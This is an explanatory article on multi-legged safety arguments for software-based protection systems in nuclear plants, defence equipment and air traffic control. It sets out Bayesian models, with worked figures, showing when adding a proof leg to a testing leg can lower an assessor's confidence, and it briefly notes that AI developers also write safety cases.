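# Whether adding a second argument leg can lower confidence in a safety claim

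## Why safety arguments came to have more than one leg

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and air traffic services write safety cases, and regulators examine them before letting a system run. This use of the term follows *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites. The standard nuclear site licence requires every operator to produce an adequate safety case.

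A safety case has to support a top-level claim about a system's safety. For systems that act only when something goes wrong, engineers usually state this claim as a limit on the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails when it has to act. For a reactor protection system, which shuts a reactor down when temperature or pressure goes outside safe limits, the claim might be that its pfd is below one in a thousand.

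A leg is one argument for the claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, describe it as assumptions, evidence and reasoning that together support a claim at a certain level of confidence. An assumption is something the leg takes as true without establishing it, such as that the simulated emergencies in a test resemble real ones. Confidence is the probability that a particular assessor gives to the claim being true. The assessor might be a regulator or anyone else who has to decide whether to accept the system. Doubt is the remaining probability, so 99% confidence leaves 1% doubt.

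The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is a property of the machine, whereas confidence is the probability a person assigns to a claim about the machine being true. Two competent people can differ in their confidence. The same leg also gives less confidence in a stricter claim, so Littlewood and Wright hold the claim fixed and compare arguments by the confidence they produce in it.

### How evidence changes confidence

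Bayes' rule determines how far a piece of evidence should move an assessor's confidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are confidence divided by doubt, so that 80% confidence means odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

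Suppose an assessor thinks that a protection system is either good, with a pfd of 1 in 10,000, or poor, with a pfd of 1 in 500. The claim is that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, which is true only of the good system, and the assessor starts out 80% confident of it. Engineers then test the system with 1,000 simulated demands and see no failures. A good system would pass this test about 90.5% of the time (0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times), and a poor one about 13.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.905 divided by 0.135, or about 6.7. Multiplying by this ratio raises the odds that the claim is true from 4 to 1 to about 27 to 1, which brings the assessor's confidence to about 96%.

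A likelihood ratio above one raises confidence and a ratio below one lowers it. A supporting leg is one whose favourable result raises confidence when it is the only evidence. When another leg is added, the assessor multiplies the odds by a new ratio, whose probabilities must take the earlier result into account. Suppose the system has passed its tests and analysts then prove the program correct. The new ratio compares how often such a proof succeeds among good systems that have passed the tests with how often it succeeds among poor systems that have also passed them. These probabilities can be quite different from the ones that would apply if nobody had run any tests.

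### Testing and proof for one system

Littlewood and Wright consider a protection system that engineers both test and prove correct. The engineers write the plant's needs, such as the temperatures and pressures at which the reactor must shut down, into a specification, a formal statement of what the system must do. Analysts can then try to prove mathematically that the program meets the specification for every possible input. If the proof succeeds and the specification is right, the software has no faults, or at least none of the class that the proof covers. The proof leg therefore depends on the assumption that the specification captures what the plant needs.

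Engineers test the running system by feeding it simulated emergencies and checking each response against a test oracle, which could be a table of expected answers, another program or a person. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) report in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* that an assessor who wants 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below one in a thousand needs to see 4,603 demands without a failure. The demands must be representative of real operation and independent of one another. A claim ten times as strict requires about 46,000 demands. However many demands are tested, the results can't support the claim if the oracle accepts wrong responses.

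Bloomfield and Littlewood divide the weaknesses of a single leg into doubtful assumptions and limited evidence, and either can be a reason to add another leg. Nobody can be sure that a formal specification matches the engineers' informal intentions, but tests that compare the system's behaviour with those intentions may expose a mismatch. When a test long enough to support the claim is not feasible, analysis of the program can supply some of the missing evidence.

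The two legs affect each other. A single failure in testing refutes the proof leg's conclusion that the software has no faults. Littlewood and Wright also expect an assessor who doubts the specification to doubt the test oracle. Suppose the specification set the shutdown temperature ten degrees too high, and the testers took their expected answers from it. The program would pass every test and the proof would succeed, but the reactor would shut down too late. A shared flaw is a false assumption of this kind, which both legs rest on and which lets an unsafe system pass both.

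### Sizewell B, Def Stan 00-55 and SW01

British regulators asked for more than one leg well before anyone had a theory of how legs combine. Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast, was an early case. In June 1989 the minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that it would have a computer-based primary protection system against all faults and a secondary system without computers against the more likely ones (Hansard 1989). Another minister later added that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until Nuclear Electric, the operator, had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

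Software made such a case hard to write. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that handles the input 10 correctly may fail on 9. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report for the government's nuclear safety advisers, says this discontinuity limits what successful tests can show. It also says that engineers must assume even surprisingly small programs contain design faults, and that they can demonstrate only quite modest reliability for software.

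The inspectorate responded with a "special case procedure" for software-based protection. Two of its inspectors, Hunns and Wainwright, explained how they applied it to the primary system in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (1992). According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, the resulting argument had two legs. One was indirect and concerned the quality of the design process. The other was a direct evaluation of the finished system through operational testing and static analysis (examining a program without running it). Both depended heavily on expert judgement.

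British nuclear inspectors still use two-legged arguments. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) calls the legs "production excellence" and "independent confidence building". Inspectors should generally credit a computer-based system with a probability of failure on demand no better than about three in ten unless the operator can give a robust justification for a better figure. The two-legged procedure is the recognised way to provide that justification. Even then, one in ten thousand is the best figure inspectors consider justifiable for any single system.

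The Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), which replaced an interim version of April 1991, set requirements for safety-related software in defence equipment. Littlewood and Wright report that it suggested a logical proof of correctness as one leg and statistical testing as the other, and they went on to model this pair.

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) made its software rules for air traffic control, known as SW01, mandatory in December 2002, and they appear in its *CAP 670 Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2003). Each software safety requirement gets a level from 1 to 5, based on how bad the consequences of failure could be and what other defences exist. In its guidance, the CAA considers a single argument insufficient, particularly above level 3. It expects a primary argument and an independent secondary one to compensate for gaps and uncertainty in the primary. The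 secondary argument need not establish the whole claim, but it should not contradict the primary. It may come from a separate team that repeats the same kind of justification, or from a different kind of evidence. At level 5, for example, the case that the software computes the right things should rest mainly on analysis, with testing as the secondary argument.

Bloomfield and Littlewood describe the two SW01 legs as one that may be complex and one that is deliberately simple. The CAA's own wording emphasises independence and barely mentions simplicity.

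Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), who drafted SW01, explain their reasons in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*. They write that evidence from a single source may "run out of steam" before it reaches the target. In their view, testing is convincing only for systems whose required average time between failures is less than about 100,000 hours, or some eleven years. They add that a deeper and more rigorous argument has more places to miss something, and that it is "comforting" to have independent evidence from elsewhere. This is a sensible engineering instinct, but an assessor cannot tell from it how much more confident to be.

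### The analogy with two channels

All three schemes draw on an idea from the design of the machines. Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two arrangement and each system a channel. If neither channel can obstruct the other, the arrangement fails only on a demand that defeats both. Any such demand would also defeat the better channel on its own, so the pair is at least as reliable as that channel, however closely the two channels' failures are related.

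How much a second system helps depends on how its failures are related to those of the first, as the Sizewell figures illustrate. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, reports that the plant's protection as a whole needed a probability of failure on demand of one in ten million. The safety case could justify one in a thousand for the computerised primary system and claimed one in ten thousand for the hard-wired secondary. The product is exactly one in ten million, but multiplying is valid only if the two systems fail independently, which no one could assume. The argument relied instead on the secondary system being so simple that one in ten thousand looked very pessimistic, and this pessimism was supposed to make up for the dependence. Littlewood objected that this trades off two very different things and presumes some knowledge of how much dependence there is.

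A second argument leg seemed to offer a similar benefit to a second channel in a safety system. An assessor might be wrong to trust the proof or wrong to trust the tests, but seemed less likely to be wrong about both. Bloomfield and Littlewood noticed that some two-legged arguments closely resemble two-channel systems in design. Separate teams that analyse the same evidence without talking to each other are like separate teams that build two channels to the same requirements. A complex leg backed by a simple one is like a computer backed by hard-wired logic. On this analogy, weaknesses common to both legs would reduce the benefit of having two, but the pair should never be less convincing than the better leg alone.

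That last step follows from the laws of probability for channels, but it was only an expectation for arguments. Bloomfield and Littlewood wrote that industry had used multi-legged arguments for years without any formal theory. They also had a warning from physics, where independent laboratories are supposed to catch one another's mistakes. A 1986 study by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found that physicists had nonetheless been overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their values for constants such as the speed of light. In 2007 Littlewood and Wright found cases of reversal, in which adding one supporting leg to another lowers confidence in the claim.

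Extra legs are also expensive. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a safety-critical system on the RER, the Paris commuter railway, that had about 20,000 lines of code and required 100 person-years for safety assurance alone. Anyone paying for another leg on that scale will want to know whether it increases confidence in the safety claim.

### Three legs for AI models

AI developers have also begun to write safety cases, often to support the claim that a model will not cause some kind of serious harm. An inability leg is an argument that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. A safeguard leg is an argument that protections such as refusals and filters prevent the harm even if the model is able to cause it. A propensity leg is an argument that the model would not cause the harm even if it could.

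A developer who has one of these legs may want to add another, following the same reasoning as nuclear and aviation regulators. Suppose each leg supports the claim on its own, and each gives a favourable result. Can an assessor who has seen both still be less confident than an assessor who has seen only one? If so, when does this happen, and how large can the drop be?

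## 2003 to 2004: first calculations, in which a second leg never hurts

Bloomfield and Littlewood began to develop the missing theory themselves in a paper they presented in San Francisco in 2003. The Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London, lists the paper as *Multi-legged Arguments*. A revised version followed in 2004.

Bloomfield and Littlewood compared a two-legged argument to a two-channel system, with confidence in the argument corresponding to the system's reliability. On this analogy, two legs are independent if multiplying their separate doubts gives the doubt that remains when they are combined. Two independent legs that each give 90% confidence would then give 99% together, because 10% of 10% is 1%. Bloomfield and Littlewood did not expect real legs to be independent in this sense, and wanted to know how much a second leg adds when they are not.

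### One leg

In their formalism, the doubt a leg leaves depends on both its evidence and its assumptions. The testing leg's 4,603 failure-free demands leave 1% doubt about the claim if that leg's assumptions are true. A successful proof leaves no doubt if the proof leg's specification is right.

To allow for false assumptions, Bloomfield and Littlewood work out the doubt separately for true and for false assumptions, then weight each figure by the probability of that case. They take the most pessimistic view of false assumptions and treat the claim as certainly false. Write e for the doubt that the evidence leaves when the assumptions are true, and p for the probability that they are false:

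doubt from one leg = e × (1 − p) + p

If e and p are both 1%, the total doubt is just under 2%, so a 1% doubt about the assumptions roughly doubles the total. Bloomfield and Littlewood set both figures to 10% in most of their examples. For a testing leg, that corresponds to about 2,300 demands without a failure. The total doubt is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, which leaves 81% confidence.

More testing lowers e but does not change p. With a 10% chance of false assumptions, even a million demands without a failure could not raise confidence above 90%. Bloomfield and Littlewood see this limit as one reason to ask for a second leg, whose assumptions might hold when those of the first do not. In a later paper with David Wright, *Confidence* (2007), they say the hardest uncertainty to deal with comes from weaknesses in the argument itself, such as doubtful assumptions.

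### Two testing legs

With two legs there are four cases, because each leg's assumptions may be true or false. Suppose that two teams test the same system, each with its own simulator and oracle, and that e and p are 10% for both. If one team's assumptions are false, the assessor relies on the other team's results alone. If both teams' assumptions are false, the claim counts as false. If both are true, Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously give the pair no more credit than a single valid leg. Doubt is therefore e in every case except the one where both sets of assumptions are false. With r for the probability of that case, the formula becomes:

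doubt from two testing legs = e × (1 − r) + r

Bloomfield and Littlewood first derive this formula for assumptions that cannot both be true, a condition that their own figures rule out, since each has a 90% chance of being true. The formula still holds under the cautious rule for two valid legs, which they adopt later in the same example. It gives these results:

| How the assumptions are related | Probability that both are false (r) | Confidence from two legs |
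|---|---|---|
| They always fail together | 0.1 | 81% |
| They tend to fail together | 0.05 | 85.5% |
| They fail together as often as independent ones would | 0.01 | 89.1% |
| They fail together half as often as that | 0.005 | 89.55% |
| They never fail together | 0 | 90% |

The cautious rule caps confidence at 90%. Bloomfield and Littlewood also try the opposite rule, under which two valid legs make the claim certain. With independent assumptions, confidence is then 97.2%, compared with 89.1% under the cautious rule. They call the opposite rule perhaps unrealistically optimistic, but the eight-point gap is nearly as wide as the whole range in the table. An assessor would need to know how much a second valid leg adds to the first, as well as how their assumptions are related.

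The calculation is shorter when both legs are proofs. Either proof establishes the claim if its assumption is true, so the only doubt left is r, the probability that both assumptions are false. Two proofs that each give 90% confidence would together give 99% if their assumptions were independent.

### A testing leg and a proof leg

The last example combines testing with proof, the pair that Def Stan 00-55 had suggested. Each leg's assumptions again have a 10% chance of being false, and the tests leave 10% doubt even when their assumptions are true. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the four cases work out as follows:

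| Testing assumptions | Proof assumption | Probability of the case | Doubt in the case | Contribution to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| False | True | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| False | False | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The contributions add up to 0.019, so the two legs together give 98.1% confidence, compared with 81% from the tests alone and 90% from the proof alone. Multiplying the two doubts, 0.19 and 0.10, gives the same 0.019. Dependence between the two sets of assumptions reduces the gain. If both sets are false with probability 0.05, confidence falls to 94.5%. If they always fail together, it falls to 90%, so the tests add nothing to the proof.

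All of this applies to favourable results. A test failure would refute the proof leg, but the testing leg might still be strong enough on its own. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, one failure and 6,635 successes still support a pfd below one in a thousand with 99% confidence, if the testing assumptions are true.

### Why assumptions might fail together

Bloomfield and Littlewood thought it unreasonable to treat the assumptions as independent. If the engineers discovered that their simulated demands did not resemble real ones, an assessor would suspect that they did not understand the plant very well, and would have less confidence in the specification too.

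They borrowed this reasoning from a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee, which explains why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Some demands are harder to program for than others, so one program's failure suggests that the demand is hard and that another program may fail on it too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates the model with five possible demands and four possible programs. A program picked at random fails on 580 of every 100,000 demands. Two programs picked separately would both fail on about 3 in 100,000 if their failures were independent. In the example, they both fail on about 370, even though the teams that wrote them did not influence each other.

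Experimental evidence also supported this. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately developed versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Assumptions could also be less likely to fail together than if they were independent. Littlewood and Miller had shown in 1989 that if two teams have to use different methods, the demands that are hard for one team may be easy for the other. The pair of programs could then be more reliable than independence would predict. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify counting on this in a real application. Bloomfield and Littlewood were a little more hopeful about arguments, because people might understand an argument's weaknesses better than those of a complex machine, and could choose a second leg that avoids them.

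They expected that, to keep the assumptions from failing together, each leg might have to assume less and would then need more evidence to give the same confidence. The gain may also be modest. For the two testing legs, halving the chance that both sets of assumptions are false raises confidence only from 89.1% to 89.55%. For testing and proof, the same change raises confidence from 98.1% to about 98.6%, which removes roughly a quarter of the remaining doubt.

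### Why these equations rule out a reversal

In all these examples, two legs give at least as much confidence as either leg alone. In *Algebraic Approach for Confidence Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Yamagata and Matsuno later cited the 2003 paper as showing that independent multi-legged arguments increase confidence.

Adding a second testing leg cannot increase doubt, whatever the numbers. The two-leg formula differs from the one-leg formula only in that r, the probability that both legs' assumptions are false, replaces p, the probability that the first leg's assumptions are false. Both sets can be false only if the first set is, so r is never larger than p.

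Testing and proof have to be compared in four cases, depending on whether the specification is right and whether the testing assumptions are true. Adding the proof to the tests removes all doubt in the cases where the specification is right and doesn't change the others. Adding the tests to the proof reduces doubt in the case where the specification is wrong but the testing assumptions are true, and doesn't change the others. Since neither addition increases doubt in any case or changes the probabilities of the cases, total doubt cannot go up.

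Keeping those probabilities the same is a simplification. The law of total probability does allow an assessor to split doubt into cases and add up the results, but once the evidence is in, both parts of each product must take it into account:

doubt after the evidence = the sum, over all cases, of (doubt in the case, given the evidence) × (probability of the case, given the evidence)

Bloomfield and Littlewood use the probability of each case before the evidence, for both one leg and two. This makes no difference if the favourable result is equally likely in every case. Otherwise, a favourable result should change the assessor's probability that the assumptions are true, but these equations leave it unchanged.

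For example, suppose 1,000 projects each have a testing leg and a proof leg. In 100 of them, a shared flaw makes both legs' assumptions false, and the system passes both the tests and the proof even though it is unsafe. In the other 900, all the assumptions are true. Half of these systems pass the tests, and the analysts complete a proof for half of those that pass.

| Stage | Projects with the shared flaw | Other projects | Share with the flaw |
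|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After passing the tests | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| After passing the tests and the proof | 100 | 225 | 31% |

Suppose, as before, that the tests leave 10% doubt when their assumptions are true. Then 45 of the 450 unflawed systems that pass the tests are also unsafe, which makes 145 unsafe systems out of 550. Confidence after the tests is therefore about 74%. The one-leg formula gives 81%, so it overstates confidence here, although it was meant to be pessimistic. After the proof, at least 100 of the remaining 325 systems are unsafe, so confidence is at most 69%.

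The same count shows how arguments differ from channels. Bloomfield and Littlewood reasoned that a two-legged argument should accept fewer false claims than one leg would, because it rejects a claim if either leg does. This is correct, since adding the proof can only reduce the number of unsafe systems accepted. But confidence depends on the proportion of accepted systems that are safe, which falls if the proof rejects a larger share of the safe systems than of the unsafe ones.

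Leaving out the update can also make confidence too low. Bloomfield and Littlewood remark that clean tests, judged against what the engineers actually wanted, should make an assessor more confident in the specification. If such tests halved the doubt about the specification to 5%, and the assumptions remained independent, confidence from the two legs would be about 99% instead of 98.1%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood called their formalism tentative and said the interplay between evidence and assumptions needed more work. The example of the 1,000 projects also does not specify whether the proof would raise confidence on its own, as a supporting leg must. Littlewood and Wright took up both matters in 2007 with a Bayesian network, a probability model in which each favourable result changes belief in the specification and the test oracle. In a conference talk that year, *Limits to Dependability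 Assurance* (2007), Littlewood traced one of the network's surprising results to doubt about assumptions "and how this changes as we see evidence".

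## 2007: a model of testing combined with proof

Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means the probabilities for B depend on A. The assessor supplies these probabilities, and Bayes' rule determines how a result at one node changes belief about all the others.

Littlewood and Wright call the proof leg the verification leg, because its evidence is that analysts have verified the system against its specification.

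### The six nodes

| Node | Meaning | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Whether the specification is correct | – |
| S | The system's true pfd | Z |
| O | Whether the test oracle is correct | Z |
| V | Whether the verification succeeds | S and Z |
| T | Whether the tests show any failures | S and O |
| C | Whether the assessor accepts the claim | V and T |

The arrow from Z to O means that doubt about the specification leads to doubt about the oracle. Rushby (2007), in *What Use is Verified Software?*, explains, using the same network, that testers derive the oracle in some way from the specification. For illustration, he supposes that the oracle has a 95% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, but only a 2% chance if the specification is wrong. The arrow from Z to S links the specification to the quality of the machine. Littlewood and Wright require that a wrong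 specification make a high pfd more likely, whatever threshold counts as high.

The model has no arrow between V and T. If the assessor knew the exact pfd and whether the specification was correct, the test result would give no information about the verification result. In practice the assessor knows neither, so each result gives some information about the other. For example, a clean test makes it more likely that the system never fails, and a system that never fails is more likely to pass verification against a correct specification.

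The assessor sees only V and T. Littlewood and Wright study the case in which the verification succeeds and the tests show no failures. In some industries, a regulator would accept the system only in this case. They note that a test failure would be unacceptable in the British nuclear industry, whatever the statistics implied.

### The probabilities

Each leg compares the system with a yardstick, which is the oracle for testing and the specification for verification. The probability of a favourable result depends on whether the yardstick is correct:

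| Favourable result | Yardstick correct | Yardstick wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A system with pfd s passes n tests | (1 − s)ⁿ | 1 |
| A perfect system (pfd of zero) passes verification | 1 − α | 1 |
| An imperfect system passes verification | ξ | 1 |

The formula for testing assumes that the simulated demands are independent and represent real operation perfectly, which Littlewood and Wright admit is unrealistic. They usually use 4,602 tests. If the oracle is correct, a system with a pfd of one in a thousand passes them all about 1% of the time, and one with a pfd of one in ten thousand does so about 63% of the time.

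The figure of 4,603 clean tests that Bloomfield and Littlewood used comes from earlier work. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed that 4,602 clean tests give 99% confidence in a pfd below one in a thousand if the assessor starts by treating all values of the pfd as equally likely. The classical calculation requires one more. The 1997 paper grew out of discussions about a reactor's software-based protection system, in which the parties accepted that they could judge every test response correctly. The 2007 model allows for doubt about the oracle, which makes those judgements.

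α is the probability that a perfect system fails verification against a correct specification, and ξ is the probability that an imperfect system passes. For simplicity, the model assumes ξ is the same whether an imperfect system fails once in a million demands or on every second demand.

Littlewood and Wright call their assumptions about a wrong oracle or specification conservative. They consider accepting a bad system the most important error to avoid, so they assume that checking a bad system against either never reveals its faults. They do not defend the assumption of error-free verification as conservative. That assumption, which sets ξ to zero, may even be too optimistic, because it means that no imperfect system ever passes verification against a correct specification.

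Under the conservative assumptions, a wrong oracle passes every system and a correct one fails some, so a clean test always makes the assessor at least slightly more suspicious of the oracle. A successful verification has the same effect on belief in the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, adapt the testing part of the network using less extreme figures, which they made up for illustration. Their wrong oracle passes half of the correct systems and 30% of the incorrect ones, while their correct oracle passes all of the correct systems and 5% of the incorrect ones. With these figures, a clean test makes the oracle more likely to be correct.

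Finally, the assessor needs a starting belief about the pfd. Littlewood and Wright allow some chance that the system is perfect and spread the remaining probability over positive values using a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In their examples of gain, this curve has a mean of one in a thousand, and an imperfect system has a 37% chance of being unsafe, meaning a pfd above one in a thousand. In total, the assessor must supply twelve numbers, including the number of tests.

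### How much the second leg adds

The doubt that remains after both legs is a ratio:

doubt = probability that a system is unsafe and passes both legs ÷ probability that a system passes both legs

Each probability is a sum over four cases, since the specification and the oracle can each be correct or wrong. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, each has an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 70% chance that both are. The system has a 50% chance of being perfect if the specification is correct and 20% if it is wrong. Both α and ξ are 10%, and the tests consist of 4,602 demands. Among 10,000 such systems, the model gives these numbers of unsafe ones:

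| Specification | Oracle | Systems | Unsafe | Unsafe and pass the tests | Unsafe and pass both legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 7,000 | 1,288 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1,000 | 184 | 184 | 18 |
| Wrong | Correct | 1,000 | 294 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1,000 | 294 | 294 | 294 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 2,060 | 481 | 313 |

Before any evidence, doubt is about 21%. About 6,467 systems pass the tests, and 481 of these are unsafe, so the doubt after testing is 7.4%. About 5,055 systems pass both testing and verification, and 313 of these are unsafe, so the doubt falls to 6.2%. Verification alone would leave a doubt of 12%. Littlewood and Wright report the last three percentages.

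Verification removes 166 of the 184 unsafe systems that passed the tests because only the oracle was wrong. It removes none of the 294 for which the specification was also wrong, because the two legs then share a flaw. These 294 make up 94% of the unsafe systems that remain.

Multiplying the separate doubts, as if the legs were independent, would give less than 1%, about a seventh of the correct figure. Combining the legs also gains little when the assessor starts with little trust in the specification and the oracle. If each has only a 40% chance of being correct, with the same covariance between them, the doubt is 0.23 after verification alone, 0.20 after testing alone, and 0.19 after both.

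### When the specification and oracle tend to be wrong together

Littlewood and Wright measure the link between the two yardsticks by a covariance. It is the probability that both are correct, minus what that probability would be if they were independent. In the example it is 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.06. They then vary the covariance while keeping each yardstick's own chance of being correct at 80%. Their formulas give the following doubts:

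| Covariance | Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is wrong | Doubt after verification | Doubt after testing | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12.3% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.06 | 50% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.10 | 70% | 12.3% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.16 | 100% | 12.3% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

Verification does not use the oracle, so the covariance does not affect the doubt left after verification alone. Doubt after testing alone rises slowly with the covariance, and doubt after both legs rises much faster. Above a covariance of about 0.10, the assessor is less confident after both legs than after testing alone. This is a reversal because each leg on its own still reduces the initial doubt of 21%.

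Littlewood and Wright wonder whether a covariance that high is implausible. At the crossing point, the correlation is about 0.63 and the oracle is wrong in 70% of the cases in which the specification is wrong. Rushby's illustrative figure for that share was 98%. The share could easily exceed 70% if testers copy their expected answers from the specification, so covariances beyond the crossing point deserve serious consideration.

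The link matters even more if verification never makes an error. Any system that passes verification against a correct specification is then perfect, so the oracle matters only when the specification is wrong. In Littlewood and Wright's example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The doubt after both legs is 0.022% if the oracle is always correct when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong then.

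In Littlewood and Wright's most favourable example, verification and testing each leave a doubt of 0.12 on their own, and together they leave 0.045, a reduction of almost two thirds. They describe this example in their abstract as reasonably plausible. They assume that the specification has a 65% chance of being correct and that the oracle has a 50% chance. Verification is more reliable than before, with α at 1% and ξ at 4%, and a system built to a wrong specification has a 40% chance of being perfect.

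They describe the covariance in this example as 0.075, slightly higher than the earlier 0.06. But the probabilities they list imply a covariance of −0.075:

| | Oracle correct | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | 25% | 40% |
| Specification wrong | 25% | 10% |

If the specification and the oracle were independent, both would be correct 32.5% of the time, but here both are correct only 25% of the time. The oracle is wrong 29% of the time when the specification is wrong, and 62% of the time when the specification is correct. Littlewood and Wright expect the opposite pattern, in which doubt about one increases doubt about the other.

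The reported doubts match the listed probabilities, so they depend on the negative covariance. If the covariance were +0.075 and everything else stayed the same, the formulas would give a doubt of 12% after verification, 13% after testing and 9.1% after both. The second leg would then remove about a quarter of the doubt left by verification, instead of almost two thirds. With independent yardsticks, the doubt after both legs would be 6.9%. A second leg helps in all these cases, but the paper's largest gain depends on a negative association that an assessor would rarely have grounds to assume.

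### Why two one-leg models don't make a two-leg model

The two-leg model is easy to reduce to one leg. Setting the number of tests to zero leaves only verification. Setting α to 0 and ξ to 1 makes every system pass verification, so a pass carries no information and only testing matters. This second reduction works only because Littlewood and Wright assume that every system passes verification when the specification is wrong.

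They found no standard way to combine the one-leg models into a two-leg model. The verification model has no node for the oracle, and neither one-leg model contains both V and T. An assessor who joins them therefore has to add assumptions about how the two results are related, such as that they are independent once the pfd and the state of the specification are known. If the assessor learned that the same hurried team had run the tests and checked the proof, that would be a reason to reject the independence assumption, even if both one-leg models seemed as good as before.

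Knowing how much doubt each leg leaves is not enough either, as the two main examples demonstrate:

| Example | Doubt after verification | Doubt after testing | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardsticks tend to be wrong together | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| Yardsticks tend not to be wrong together | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |

The verification legs in the two examples are about equally strong. The testing leg is much weaker in the second example, yet the two legs together leave less doubt there than in the first. An assessor who knew only how convincing each leg was would probably have expected the second example to leave more doubt.

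Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion about safety arguments in general. The usual diagram of an argument shows which claims support which others, but not how the supporting claims depend on one another. Software therefore cannot derive a suitable network from the diagram, and building one takes what they call "a creative act".

Some proofs would also need a different network. Littlewood and Wright use a single node for the specification, assuming that analysts verify the system against everything it has to do. Rushby points out that many proofs cover much less, such as only the absence of errors like division by zero. For such a proof, he thinks an assessor could split the network into one part for what the analysts verified and another for everything else.

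He sees more difficulty with properties that merely follow from the full specification, as the absence of such errors should. Evidence for a claim does not always support what follows from the claim. Suppose someone draws a card from a shuffled pack and reveals that it is an ace. The chance that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is a red card, but the chance that the card is red is still 1 in 2.

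## 2007: a supporting proof that lowers confidence

A successful verification is good evidence that a system is perfect, and a perfect system certainly has a pfd below one in a thousand. As with the ace of hearts, though, this does not guarantee that a successful verification raises confidence in the claim about the pfd. Littlewood and Wright ran a numerical search for beliefs under which a second supporting leg lowers confidence, and they found some. Their main example combines 10,006 tests without a failure and a successful verification:

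| Evidence | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 | 1 in 5 |
| Successful verification | 0.9659 | 1 in 29 |
| Clean tests | 0.999627 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Both | 0.9671 | 1 in 30 |

Each leg raises confidence on its own, so both are supporting legs. But when an assessor who has seen the clean tests learns that the verification also succeeded, their doubt grows 88-fold. A regulator who required 99% confidence would accept the system after the tests but refuse it after learning that the verification had succeeded.

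### The example in whole numbers

The main probabilities in this example can be reconstructed, with rounding, as counts out of 100,000 systems. For all the assessor knows, any of these could be the system under review. Of the 100,000, 970 are perfect. Another 79,000 contain faults but are safe, meaning that their pfd is below one in a thousand. A further 20,000 are unsafe in ways that a correct oracle would expose. The last 30 are unsafe and have a shared flaw, because both their specification and their oracle are wrong.

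The tests pass every system except the plainly unsafe ones. Verification against a correct specification is much stricter. A perfect system passes about 88% of the time, and an imperfect one passes about once in 200,000 attempts. All 30 flawed systems pass verification because of the model's assumption that a wrong specification never exposes a fault.

| | Systems | Pass the tests | Pass verification | Pass both |
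|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 970 | 970 | 850 | 850 |
| Safe but imperfect | 79,000 | 79,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Plainly unsafe | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe with a shared flaw | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100,000 | 80,000 | 880 | 880 |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.9996 | 0.966 | 0.966 |

The rounded figures leave out two effects. In the full model, the tests also reject about 2% of the safe but imperfect systems, and they catch roughly one unsafe system that has a wrong specification but a correct oracle. Catching that system makes the published confidence slightly higher after both legs than after verification alone.

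Verification helps on its own because it removes a larger share of the unsafe systems than of the safe ones. It removes all 20,000 plainly unsafe systems and 99% of the safe ones. Once the tests have removed the plainly unsafe systems, however, verification rejects 79,120 safe systems and keeps all 30 unsafe ones that have the shared flaw. A rule requiring both legs would therefore reject nearly every safe system that passed the tests and none of the unsafe ones.

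### The condition for a reversal

Bayes' rule gives the exact condition. T stands for clean tests, V stands for a successful verification, and "safe" means the claim is true of the system. P(V | T, safe) is the probability that a safe system that has passed the tests also passes verification.

odds after both = odds after the tests × P(V | T, safe) ÷ P(V | T, unsafe)

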